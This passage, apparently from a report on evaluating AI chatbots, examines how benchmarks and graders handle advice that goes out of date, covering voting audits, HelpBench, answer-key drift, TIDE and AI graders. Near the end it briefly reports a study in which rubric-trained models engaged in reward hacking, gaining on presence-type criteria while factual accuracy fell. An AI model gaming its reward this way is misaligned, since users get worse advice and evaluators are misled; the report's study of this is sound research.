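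A separate code for outdated answers helps, but some answers are still hard to classify. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, which ISD coded as inaccurate rather than outdated. But Election Day in 2025 was 4 November, so the model may have kept the old day and updated only the year.

Other audits combine even more kinds of failure in one figure. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of the answers on elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An up-to-date answer could presumably still fail because of the sources it cited. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. That figure is closer to what a voter needs to know, but it also counts mistakes other than stale facts.

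When an audit pools its errors, the rate of stale answers could be anything from zero to the full figure.

| Audit | What the rate covers | Rate | Possible rate of stale answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026, English | Outdated answers only | 6% | About 6% |
| Gardner, October 2026, voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate answers | 13.9% | 0 to 13.9% |
| States United, autumn 2025, ChatGPT | Any factual error | 8.2% | 0 to 8.2% |
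| States United, autumn 2025, Google AI | Any factual error | 6.9% | 0 to 6.9% |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI, May 2026, elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% | 0 to 36% |

The share of wrong answers that are outdated depends on the models and the questions, so ISD's audit is a weak basis for estimating how many of the October answers were stale. Half of the wrong English answers in the audit were outdated, and the same share would make about 7% of the October answers stale. But DeepSeek, which gave many of the audit's outdated answers, was not in the October test, and autocomplete suggestions are unlikely to focus on recent changes in state law as much as ISD's questions did.

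A developer who knows only that 13.9% of answers were wrong cannot tell whether to work first on outdated answers or invented ones. To correct a chatbot that repeats Arizona's old signature deadline, the developer has to supply a current source and make the chatbot prefer it. If the chatbot invented the deadline, the current source may already have been available.

### How far the results carry

An audit can show that a particular product gave a stale answer to a specific question on a specific date. Testers who repeat the question can also estimate how often the product gives a stale answer to it. McBain's team asked each question 100 times, while ISD asked each of its questions once per model and language. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so a small gap between two models ISD tested may be due to chance.

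The products also change quickly. Google changed the format of its election answers partway through States United's second round. After the October test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, so the one-in-four figure may be out of date. The rules also change. ISD published its June results in September, after Arizona's primary, when it was too late for anyone to act on the correct date.

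There seems to be no comparable audit that counts outdated answers separately for advice on tax, benefits or immigration, or for advice to people whose partners track or harass them through their phones. ISD's researchers warn against assuming that chatbots do as well on other civic questions as on elections, which get unusual attention from officials, charities and journalists. A change in a benefits rule may get a single page on a government website while older pages repeat the previous rule for years, which would make stale answers more common than in the voting audits. Stale answers could also be less common, because ISD deliberately chose states with unsettled rules, and a benefit that has not changed for ten years gives a chatbot no old version to repeat.

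## Why can a fixed rubric not tell current advice from stale advice?

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could count outdated voting answers because its researchers wrote fresh reference answers for that one audit. For a benchmark, experts usually write a rubric once, and developers then score one model after another against it. If a helpline changes its number after the rubric is written, the scores will not reflect the change.

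### The argument step by step

Suppose a helpline changes its number on 1 May. A chatbot gives the old number in March, when it still works, and gives the same number in June, after it has stopped working.

1. A fixed rubric's score depends on the answer alone. For an answer *a*, call the score *S*(*a*).
2. Whether the answer is correct depends on both the answer and the governing date *g*. Call this *C*(*a*, *g*).
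3. Between March and June, *C* changes from right to wrong, but *S*(*a*) stays the same because *a* has not changed.
4. A high score is therefore a mistake in June, and a low score is a mistake in March.

The argument holds whatever the rubric's wording or points, so better criteria cannot solve the problem. It applies only when the governing date moves, so it doesn't affect questions with a fixed date, like the German tenant's. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, partly avoids the problem because experts write time limits into the criteria. But someone who asks for a helpline needs the number that works today, and a question about a past date cannot test whether an AI gives that number.

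A grader that knew about the new number could overrule the rubric, but rubric designers usually try to prevent this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls for criteria that graders can judge without outside context or specialist knowledge. In *LifeSearch*, experts likewise write their criteria so that graders don't need to browse the web. This makes grading inexpensive and consistent, but it also means that an answer keeps its old mark after it goes out of date.

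### Scoring a stale and a current answer

Suppose two chatbots answer the helpline question in June. One gives the old number and the other gives the new one. The answers are otherwise identical, and both tell the user to call the emergency services if in immediate danger.

A rubric with general criteria might award five points for giving a crisis contact, three for mentioning the emergency services and two for not telling the user to wait and see. An answer that gives a disconnected crisis line can then earn the same ten points as one that gives a working line.

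A rubric with a specific criterion might award five points for giving the helpline's old number, three for giving no other number for the helpline and two for mentioning the emergency services. This was the better rubric in March, when the old number was still correct, because it would have penalized a chatbot for inventing a number. In June, after the number changed, the same rubric gives the stale answer ten points and the current answer only the two for mentioning the emergency services.

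The benchmark's authors could also see the problem coming and leave the question out. Neither answer then gets a score.

| Test design | Stale answer in June | Current answer in June |
|---|---|---|
| General criterion: "gives a crisis contact" | 100% | 100% |
| Specific criterion: gives the old number | 100% | 20% |
| Question left out | No score | No score |

An omitted question is easy to overlook because the published average is the same whether chatbots would have passed or failed it. Suppose a benchmark of 450 questions reports an average of 82%. Adding 50 questions about facts that can change could lower the average to 74% if chatbots failed them all, or raise it to 84% if they passed them all, and readers couldn't predict the new average from the old one.

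### HelpBench

Many rubrics for advice follow HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its criteria have no formal link to the medical evidence. Without such a link, nobody can look up which criteria to change when a medical guideline changes.

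*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench, with medical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. Some of the 28 may be outdated, but others may never have been right. Some may also be errors in the comparison, because the 28 are only 2.8% of the total and the AI model that made the comparison had an assumed error rate of up to 3%.

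Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026), in *HelpBench*, used a similar design for advice on digital privacy, safety and security. They selected 450 questions from Reddit posts written between 2021 and 2024, with 50 on each of nine topics, including scams, harassment and lost accounts. They reworded the questions to protect the people who posted them. One question is whether somebody with physical access to a user's AirPods could track the user's location.

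For each question, one expert drafted the factual criteria and a second checked them. They drew on their own knowledge, companies' support pages and tests of the products, and could start from an AI-written draft. Each criterion is worth one, two, three or five points. An answer earns points for including what a positive criterion describes and for leaving out what a negative one describes. Every rubric also has criteria for delivery, such as whether the answer gives more information than the question warrants.

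The prompt for drafting rubrics calls for decisive criteria. If a platform lets users block each other, the criterion should be "States that blocking is possible", not "States whether or not blocking is possible", because the vaguer version would give full marks to a wrong answer. But if the platform removes the feature, the decisive criterion goes out of date, and the matching negative criterion penalises answers that correctly say blocking is impossible.

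One published rubric shows how many points a current answer could lose. The user moves sensitive files into an encrypted Cryptomator vault, shreds the vault and asks whether all this is necessary. Of the rubric's 43 points, five are for saying that the method is not completely effective, five for not implying that it is secure, and five for explaining that moving a file into the vault leaves a recoverable copy outside it. If a later version of Cryptomator reliably erased that copy, an answer that correctly described the new version would lose all 15 points and score at most 65%, while the stale answer could still score 100%.

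An AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, applies the rubrics. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.96 on the factual criteria and 0.78 on the delivery criteria. This is good evidence that it follows the factual criteria as the experts meant them, but it would follow outdated ones just as closely. Its prompt contains the question, the answer, the rubric and the grading rules, but no date.

Meiklejohn and colleagues asked 18 models every question five times and collected 40,500 answers. The average score was 82%, and the best model, GPT 5.0, averaged 87%. But 14% of the answers scored below 65%. For 7% of the questions, all 18 models averaged below 65%.

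Some of the low-scoring answers were dangerous. When asked about removing spyware in a situation involving domestic violence, most models gave technical steps without warning that sudden removal could provoke the abuser. One model suggested that a user hiding from an abuser wear a disguise to a shop because "abusers rarely go to stores midday", which would be bad advice in any year. The paper does not describe outdated advice as a type of failure, but that is weak evidence that it was rare, since the rubrics could not separate it from other errors.

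The team acknowledges that menus and features change quickly, so advice that was correct when they wrote the rubrics "may become obsolete". They therefore left out questions whose answers depend on a particular version of an app or operating system, and excluded Reddit posts about obsolete technology. This keeps the remaining rubrics valid for longer, but it also removes important questions. For example, someone leaving an abuser may urgently need to know where to turn off location sharing on a particular version of their phone's software.

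With these omissions, HelpBench still includes questions about facts that can change, such as whether Discord can restore deleted channels and what happens when someone uses a dating app's "Hide & unmatch" feature. The companies could change how either works, and the questions don't specify a version. Nobody seems to have published a count of outdated HelpBench criteria.

Outdated criteria will make it harder to compare new models with old ones. Within most model families, newer versions scored between three points lower and two points higher than their predecessors, and Meiklejohn and colleagues conclude that models are not improving much. Their rubrics were still fairly new, so outdated criteria probably explain little of that result. In a few years, though, a new model could score lower for correctly describing a feature that has changed since the rubric was written.

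### How many answer keys go out of date?

An answer key amounts to a rubric with a single criterion, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, so evidence about old keys also applies to specific criteria. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five widely used question sets released between 2017 and 2023. Between 2% and 20% of the questions in each set were time-sensitive, meaning that they had a checkable answer that could change.

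For each of these questions they compared the stored key *k*, the current answer *c*, which they found by web search in July 2025, and a model's response *r*. They defined three measures, each calculated over the time-sensitive questions only:

- The **Dataset Drift Score** is the share of questions where *k* ≠ *c*, meaning that the key is outdated.
- The **Evaluation Misleading Rate** is the share where *r* = *c* but *r* ≠ *k*, meaning that the model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong.
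- The **Temporal Alignment Gap** is the share where *r* = *c* minus the share where *r* = *k*. It is positive if the model agrees with current facts more often than with the key.

For example, the answer key for a question about the most populous country lists China. India has since overtaken China, so the question raises the drift score. A model that answers "India" also raises the misleading rate.

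The misleading rate leaves out stale answers that the key marks right, but the published figures are enough to work out their share. Responses that match both *k* and *c* cancel out of the gap, so

Temporal Alignment Gap = Evaluation Misleading Rate − share of stale answers marked right.

Subtracting the gap from the misleading rate therefore gives the missing share.

By July 2025, the answer keys were outdated for 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24% across the models and question sets.

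The highest and lowest drift scores don't fit the paper's other results. A response can't match both the key and the current answer when they differ, so if 64% of BoolQ's keys were outdated, GPT-4o-mini's scores against the key and against current facts could add up to at most 136%, but they add up to 151%. In Natural Questions, 35% of the same model's responses matched the key or the current answer but not both, which should be impossible if only 24% of the keys were outdated. The AI judge, which compared answers two at a time, may have been inconsistent. The web search was also imperfect, since human reviewers accepted about 90% of a sample of its answers. "About a third" is probably a safer summary than either extreme.

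The TriviaQA results have no such contradiction. The dataset's 251 time-sensitive questions show how an outdated answer key can distort a comparison between models. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Model | Right by the 2017 key | Right by July 2025 facts | Current answers marked wrong | Stale answers marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 111 | 130 | 50 | 31 |
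| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 87 | 31 | 40 |
| Ministral-8B | 73 | 94 | 46 | 25 |

Llama-3.1-8B gets 23 more questions right than Ministral-8B when graded with the old key, but seven fewer when graded against current facts, which is close to a tie. Someone who chose Llama for its better score on the old key would be choosing it partly for its stale answers.

A test can also cause stale answers. BoolQ includes a passage with each question, and some passages are old. Without the passages, GPT-4o-mini agreed with current facts 4 percentage points more often than with BoolQ's answer key, but when given the passages, it agreed with the key 15 points more often than with current facts.

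All eight models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the misleading rates and alignment gaps are weak evidence about the models people use now. The drift scores don't have this limit because they compare the answer key with current facts and involve no model. But only about 3% of all the questions in the five sets had outdated keys, so these would hardly change an overall score. Facts that can change would presumably make up a much larger share of a test on crisis contacts and legal deadlines.

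### Outdated keys and newer models

Newer models run into the same problem. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models between July and October 2026 on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. One question asks for the minimum length of preventive treatment for an Aboriginal teenager who has had acute rheumatic fever but does not have heart disease. The answer key, based on a 2017 review, said ten years or until age 21, but the Australian guideline had cut the ten years to five in 2020. Nineteen models lost the mark for giving the current answer, and eight got it for giving the 2017 answer.

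To guard against this, the benchmark records a source, an access date and a supporting quotation for each question, and a program fetches the source again to check that the quotation is still there. The program can confirm that the 2017 review still contains the sentence, but not that the guideline still agrees with it. Epstein corrected the key in October, which changed each model's overall score by 0.7 points.

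*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert audit of MedGUIDE, a benchmark based on US cancer guidelines. Only 43.8% of MedGUIDE's questions on the main type of lung cancer still match the latest guideline, compared with 92.2% of those on liver cancer. A model that always followed the current lung cancer guideline could therefore score at most about 44%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85%. If the audit is right, Gemini earned at least 41 of those percentage points by giving advice that the guideline no longer supports.

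Huang and colleagues also trained a small model on newer cancer guidelines. Its score fell from 33% to 23% on MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions but rose from 45% to 58% on lung cancer questions with current answer keys. The second set covers cancer staging rather than treatment decisions, so outdated keys may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who looked only at MedGUIDE would have concluded that the update made the model worse.

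An old answer key can also hide many models' weaker grasp of current facts. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed, and found that they did better on the older knowledge. An answer key written before the changes would have made these models look better informed than they were.

### Could rubrics reward habits instead of facts?

Defenders of fixed rubrics can reply that a rubric should reward good habits, which go out of date more slowly than facts. It could award points for naming the organisation that runs a helpline or asking which country the user lives in. For a question about British employment tribunals, it could award points for asking when the dismissal happened, which was a sensible criterion before the time limit changed on 1 October 2026 and remains one now.

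HealthBench already has some criteria of this type. Its seven themes include seeking context, responding under uncertainty and global health, according to *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026). Yang's team condensed thousands of HealthBench's case-specific criteria into 29 general principles and trained models on the ones relevant to each question. These models did about as well as models trained on the original criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got worse results from general criteria, but they applied the same short list to every question. Both teams measured success largely with HealthBench's fixed criteria, so neither result shows whether the answers were up to date.

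Rewarding habits solves part of the problem. A chatbot that asks where the user lives is less likely to give a contact for the wrong country, and one that asks for the date of a dismissal can apply the right time limit if it knows both the old limit and the new one. If the chatbot names the organisation that runs a helpline, the user can check the number, and the criterion for naming the organisation can stay in the rubric after the number changes.

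But the rubric still doesn't check the number. Suppose both June answers also name the charity's website as the place to confirm it. Both earn the extra points, even though one gives a dead number. A point for warning that the information may be out of date would have the same limit, because both answers could include the warning. A user with time might check the website, but someone in crisis will probably dial the number first.

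Criteria that grade habits can also expire if they name a particular source. Sending people with eating disorders to NEDA's helpline was good practice until the charity closed it in 2023. The criterion "Names a suitable helpline" would have stayed valid after the closure, but a grader would need to know which helplines still exist.

### When developers train models on rubrics

Developers also use rubrics to train models, and an outdated criterion can then make the answers themselves worse. In the method that Gunjal and colleagues describe, the model writes 16 answers to each question and an AI grader checks them against the rubric. If criterion *j* is worth *w*ⱼ points and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

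*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ.

Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Under the specific helpline rubric, an answer with the old number would get a reward of 1 and an answer with the new number would get 0.2. If all 16 answers give the old number, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Once the model begins to give the new number in some of its answers, training pushes it back towards the old one. Under the general rubric, both numbers earn the same reward, so training does not favour either.

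Nobody seems to have measured the effect of training a model on outdated rubrics. The closest evidence comes from studies of other reward errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes wrong reference answers from grader mistakes. An outdated criterion is like a wrong reference answer, so a more accurate grader would not correct it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the pattern of grading errors matters more than how common they are. Random errors mostly slow training down. The worst outcomes come from errors that a model can learn to exploit on many questions, such as accepting any answer that opens with a certain phrase. An outdated fact in a rubric causes a systematic error, since it favours the same wrong answer every time, but it affects only the questions that depend on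 it. The review found that errors tied to particular questions either reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. An outdated rubric would therefore probably teach a model some old facts without ruining its other answers.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that training can succeed with an imperfect grader. This is only mildly reassuring for advice that goes out of date, because the study measures a grader's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with a better grader's on the same criteria. If a criterion contains an old phone number, both graders will correctly mark a stale answer as meeting it, and the comparison will show no error. The study also did not examine which errors lead to which training outcomes.

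General criteria carry a different risk. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science rubrics with a strong grader. AI judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but those without them preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria about whether an answer contains something, while factual correctness declined. "Gives a crisis contact" is one such criterion, so a model trained on it might learn to give more phone numbers without learning which ones work. The study did not test this, and its evidence on what caused the decline is only correlational.

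Training rubrics can also be out of date from the start. Gunjal and colleagues had AI models write rubrics from existing reference answers, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method that builds them from web pages. If the reference answer or web page is out of date, the rubric may be too. Such a mistake is harder to fix in training than in a test. Epstein could correct the rheumatic fever key and rescore the stored answers without running any model again. A developer who had used the same key in training would also have to retrain the model or find another way to stop it repeating the old rule.

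## How can a test check whether advice is current?

A fixed rubric goes out of date because it stores an answer without the dates when that answer is right. Testers can store those dates too, and give each question a governing date to compare with them. For example, since 1 October 2026, some workers in Britain have had three months to take an employer to a tribunal under the old limit, while others have had six months under the new one.

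### One question from start to finish

The tester starts with a question a user might ask: "I was dismissed on 2 October 2026. How long do I have to claim unfair dismissal?" The date of the dismissal determines which time limit applies, regardless of when the worker asks. The test covers Great Britain only, because Northern Ireland has its own employment law. A question about contract claims would need one version for Scotland and another for England and Wales, because the longer limit began on different days there.

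The tester should take the answer from a versioned source, in this case the employment statute as it stood on 2 October. The tester also has to read the rules that brought the amendment into force, because under those rules, whether the amendment applies depends on the date of the dismissal, not the date of the claim. Having a language model work out the new text from the amending act would be risky. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

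The tester then stores the answer, six months, with a start date of 1 October 2026 and no end date. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) uses the same format for Chinese criminal and procedural law. Law students marked the dates between which each provision applied, across 13 versions from 2000 to 2025. The tribunal record should also list equivalent answers, such as the deadline, 1 April 2027.

The answer key should include the previous answer as well as the current one. If a chatbot says "three months", the scorer can then identify this as the old limit and count the answer as stale. An answer of "four months" matches neither the old limit nor the current one, so it is wrong for some other reason. Without the old limit, the scorer would count both answers in a single error rate.

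Next the tester writes a second question, identical except that the dismissal happened on 28 September, which makes the right answer three months. A chatbot that always gives the newest rule would pass the October question and fail this one, while a chatbot with outdated information would do the reverse.

One mistake does more harm than the other. If both workers ask in early December 2026, the wrong answer could make the September worker lose the claim, but it would only make the October worker hurry. The tester might give the first error ten harm points and the second error one point.

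| Answer for 28 September | Answer for 2 October | Type of error | Wrong answers | Harm points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Six months | None | 0 | 0 |
| Three months | Three months | Stale answer | 1 | 1 |
| Six months | Six months | Current-version error | 1 | 10 |
| Six months | Three months | Both | 2 | 11 |

To score the whole test, the tester multiplies each error's points by how often it occurs in repeated runs and adds up the results. The points are a matter of judgement and depend on when the user asks. By mid-January, when the old limit would have run out, the stale answer would warrant far more than one point. The tester should therefore publish the plain count of stale answers next to the weighted score.

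Asking a chatbot when the law changed can help explain why it gave outdated advice. *LexKairos* tests separately whether a model can state when a statute took effect and whether it can apply that date to a case. If a chatbot can state that the limit changed on 1 October but still gives the October worker the answer "three months", newer training data is unlikely to help.

Both tribunal questions state a date, so their answers will stay the same unless a later law or ruling changes them retroactively. But many users give no date and write, for example, "I was dismissed yesterday". The test needs this undated version too, and its correct answer changed on 1 October. The tester therefore sets a date for the next review, checks the source then and on any date when a scheduled change takes effect, and opens a new record if the answer changes. The old record can stay in use as a dated question.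 Few people need a helpline's number from last year, so the tester retires that record and keeps the number only to recognise outdated answers.

### From news quizzes to dated databases

Researchers developed most of this method on news and general knowledge. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) gave every question a date, written in the prompt as "Today is Wednesday, May 6, 2020". The answers came from about 11 million news articles published between 2007 and 2020. The team added the 2020 articles in stages and checked each quarter whether the models had learned the new facts and kept the old ones. According to *OKBench* (2025), nobody has updated the dataset since its publication, so it can't test whether a chatbot's knowledge is current.

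Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) replaced the questions in their test, *RealTime QA*, every Saturday. They took about 30 new multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week, and accepted answers until the next set came out. They found that GPT-3 tended to give outdated answers when its search results did not contain the right one. News quizzes mostly cover recent events, but advice also depends on older facts that may have quietly changed.

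*HalluLens* (2025) reports that the regular updates ended in December 2023. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the cost of preparing questions by hand.

FreshQA, a test introduced in *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), keeps the same questions and updates their answers. It has 600 questions, some about facts that never change and others about facts that change within a year. Each question has an expected date for its next review, and the team left out any whose answer was likely to change more than once a week. A copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms lists a version from May 2025 with the next due a week later, so the updates continued for at least a year and a half.

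Vu and colleagues give each answer a relaxed score, based only on the main answer, and a strict score, which requires every claim to be correct and up to date. Under the strict score, an answer that warns that its information may be old gets credit only if the fact clearly has not changed. This rule is sensible for helplines, because a warning does not make a disconnected number more useful.

Kim and colleagues automated much of the work with TDBench, which generates questions from temporal databases, where each row of a table has a start and an end date. One row might record that Obama was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017. The method first looks for columns that together determine another column at any given time, as country and role determine the name of the president. A program then writes database queries using 13 relations between two periods, such as "before", "during"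 and "overlap". GPT-4o turns each query into an ordinary question, and the database supplies the answer. When somebody corrects a row, the questions that depend on it change too.

GPT-4o turned queries into questions correctly only 91.5% of the time, so this step is a weak point. A mistranslated question may not match its stored answer, and a tester would have to read the questions to find these errors.

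The same process could use a directory of helplines, with columns for the service, country, number, start date and end date. It assumes that a service has one number at a time, but callers can reach the US suicide line through both 988 and the old ten-digit number. The tester would have to accept either number, or ask instead which service answers a given number on a given date.

TDBench also checks the dates a model gives to support its answer. Kim and colleagues tested eight models on current facts from Wikipedia. On average, the models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time, but gave both the right answer and the right dates only 35.2% of the time. The gap was twice as large for questions about same-sex marriage laws. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's chatbots perform. The gap matters for advice because a user whose case falls near a change in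 the law needs the effective date to know which rule applies.

In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) store a program with each question instead of an answer. When the tester puts the question to a model, the program opens an official website and extracts the current answer. The benchmark has 320 questions in Chinese, on subjects including weather, transport and public safety. An AI agent wrote most of the code, which cut the human work per question from about four hours to three minutes.

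During the test, website changes broke about 5% of the programs, and a second agent repaired them all. This agent starts a repair when a program crashes, returns nothing or returns something obviously invalid. An outdated official page causes none of these problems, so the program would keep returning the old answer as the correct one.

### TIDE

TIDE, the customs benchmark by Sobhani and colleagues, is the closest match to the tribunal example. Its 3,050 questions come from 644 legal documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Most of the documents are short orders that set or amend rules such as duty rates. The team used a language model to sort the provisions on each topic into a timeline of orders and values, and to write questions from the whole timeline. Two customs experts then reviewed every question and answer. They rated 94.9% of the answers correct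 on first reading and repaired or replaced the rest.

In one question, a flight crew member who began working on international flights in 2012 asks how the duty-free baggage allowance has changed. The allowance was US$100 in 2012; US$300 in 2016, 2023 and 2024; and US$150 in 2025. A chatbot with data only up to 2024 would give the current allowance as US$300, twice the real amount.

Sobhani and colleagues tested nine models in three settings. In the closed-book setting, a model received only the question. With retrieval, it also received up to ten clauses that a search had picked by similarity of meaning, without regard to date. In the third setting, it received the full documents used to write the question. The table gives the best score among the nine models on each task, in per cent.

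| Task | Questions | Closed-book | Retrieval | Supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right order, code or date from four options | 354 | 70.2 | 85.0 | 91.9 |
| Put undated changes in order | 207 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 66.7 |
| Judge whether a statement about a rule is accurate | 498 | 61.9 | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| Find a value in a single named order | 562 | 41.8 | 94.1 | 88.0 |
| Work out which of several orders applies on a date | 363 | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
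| Work out a date such as "six years later", then the rule | 463 | 12.4 | 48.0 | 68.0 |
| Explain how or why a rule changed | 487 | 28.0 | 48.6 | 61.0 |
| Correct a wrong version stated in the prompt | 116 | 7.9 | 25.1 | 27.6 |
| Best average of any one model | 3,050 | 35.4 | 58.1 | 68.5 |

Models easily found a value in a single order once they had the text. They had more trouble deciding which order applied, even with all the relevant documents, because they also had to work out how the orders replaced one another. Having to search for the documents, rather than being given them, hurt performance most when models had to put changes in chronological order. That task requires the whole history, so results suffer if the search misses one clause.

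Guessing inflates some of the scores. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, and the closed-book score of 61.9% for judging statements is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The published percentages fit a set in which 257 of the 498 statements contained an error. In the closed-book test, Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 92% of these but judged only 60% of all the statements correctly, so it must also have rejected about three quarters of the accurate ones.

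For answers in free text, TIDE uses a "date gate". Three AI graders vote on whether the answer has the right meaning and on whether it gives each date in the reference answer. A program then calculates the score:

- If the reference answer has no date, the score is 1 for the right meaning and 0 otherwise.
- If it has one date, a wrong date scores 0, the right date with the wrong meaning scores 0.5, and getting both right scores 1.
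- If it has *n* dates, where *n* is at least two, and the model gets *m* of them right, the score is 0.5 × *m*/*n*. The model earns the other 0.5 only if the meaning and all the dates are right.

The reference answer on the baggage allowance names five years. A chatbot that got everything right except the 2025 cut would score 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4, even though it would mislead the crew member about the next flight. The main results avoid this problem because they count only answers with full marks.

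The gate is also strict about the effective date, which users may not need. On a question with one date, a chatbot that gives the right duty rate but the wrong effective date scores zero, even though one with the wrong rate and the right date scores half. A test of helplines or deadlines should use the phone number or the deadline as the gate and score the effective date separately.

The last task in the table resembles a common situation, such as when a tenant pastes a landlord's letter into a chatbot and the letter confidently states last year's rule. In one TIDE question, the prompt wrongly states that a 2017 order created tax concessions for LED lamps under the Customs Act 2023. The order was about mobile phones, and the lamp concessions came five years later. Even with the right documents in the same prompt, no model scored above 27.6% on this task.

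Sobhani and colleagues conclude that models follow a confident false statement over the official text. But the score doesn't measure how often this happens, because a model that rejected the claim about LED lamps but left out one of the dates in the reference answer would not get full marks. The 27.6% is how often the best model replaced the wrong version with a complete, dated correction. Models may notice the mistake more often than that.

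### Graders with outdated knowledge

An AI grader has a knowledge cutoff too. If the chatbot and the grader were both trained on a helpline's old number, the grader may mark that number correct. This may be especially likely when the same company made both, since they probably share training data.

Graders given an answer key only have to compare two texts, but they sometimes depart from the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in four question sets with different ones and told 13 models to grade against the replacements. The graders often failed chatbot answers that matched the replacements because they had learned different answers.

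With random replacements on FreshQA's questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.1%. Some of these replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who had never played football as the best goalkeeper. The team also tried plausible replacements, which are more like a new phone number or deadline. With those, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 89.6% and GPT-5's hardly changed.

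Better instructions helped but did not solve the problem. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key cut its loss on the random FreshQA replacements from 33 percentage points to 22. Having it reason step by step reduced the loss for plausible replacements but slightly increased it for random ones.

*Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may be worse graders in such conflicts, but its evidence on GPT-5.2 comes from answering questions, not grading. The direct comparison by Lee and colleagues gives more reason to trust newer graders, although larger models in the same family were not reliably better.

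The same study found the conflict weakest for facts that change quickly and strongest for facts that had long been stable. This is a problem when long-standing safety advice changes. A grader trained on decades of text recommending abdominal thrusts for a choking adult might wrongly fail an answer that starts with back blows, even though the American Heart Association has advised starting with them since October 2025.

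### Choosing a way to score

The simplest remedy is not to use an AI grader. Cymbler and colleagues check tax answers by matching article numbers and values, because they expect an AI grader to share the models' bias. This method works well for phone numbers once a program has removed spaces and country codes. Matching can still fail when an answer mentions the old number only to say that it no longer works, or gives the old and new numbers without saying which to call. A person can settle these cases by reading the few answers that contain an old number.

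Matching works less well for advice such as "start with back blows, then alternate", which a chatbot can word in many ways. A grader with the dated answer key suits such advice better. When Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 with the current key, it agreed with people on at least 108 of 109 answers in each of three runs. For TIDE, two experts rated the three graders' decisions at an average of 94 out of 100. Prior and colleagues also validated their grader against experts.

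These figures average over easy and hard cases. Many of Zhou and colleagues' questions concern the last few days, and the grader had probably learned nothing about those days that could conflict with the answer key. Before relying on a grader, a tester should measure how well it agrees with experts on facts that changed after a long stable period.

A grader that can search the web doesn't need a stored answer. D'Angelo's *Real-Time Fact Checking for LLM Outputs* describes such a tool from Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI. The tester writes a criterion such as "does not recommend an end-of-life version", and the grader searches the web to see whether the answer meets it. This criterion remains valid when the software changes because it doesn't contain the fact being checked. Another criterion in the article requires the answer to name Satya Nadella as Microsoft's current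 chief executive, and it would go out of date like any fixed rubric.

Searching brings back the problem of outdated web pages. If the chatbot and the grader both find the same old page, the grader will confirm the stale answer. D'Angelo acknowledges that search results can be wrong and gives no accuracy figures for the tool. The tool can save earlier verdicts to avoid paying for repeated searches. This is useful during development, but reusing those verdicts in a test run months later would defeat its purpose.

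Search is probably more useful for checking the answer key than for grading each answer. HelpBench, the benchmark of advice on digital safety, had 450 questions and 40,500 answers. D'Angelo quotes a price of $10 per 1,000 searches for two large providers in late 2025. At that price, one search per answer would cost $405, plus the cost of running the grader, while one search per question would cost $4.50. With one search per question, a person could also check every apparent change, and the grader would use the same key for all the chatbots.

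Experts are the best judges of unclear cases, but they cannot read every answer. They are most useful for checking questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm, facts that changed recently, and answers on which other methods disagree. They should also check some of the answers that the grader passed, because otherwise stale answers it wrongly accepted will go unnoticed.

### When few answers are stale

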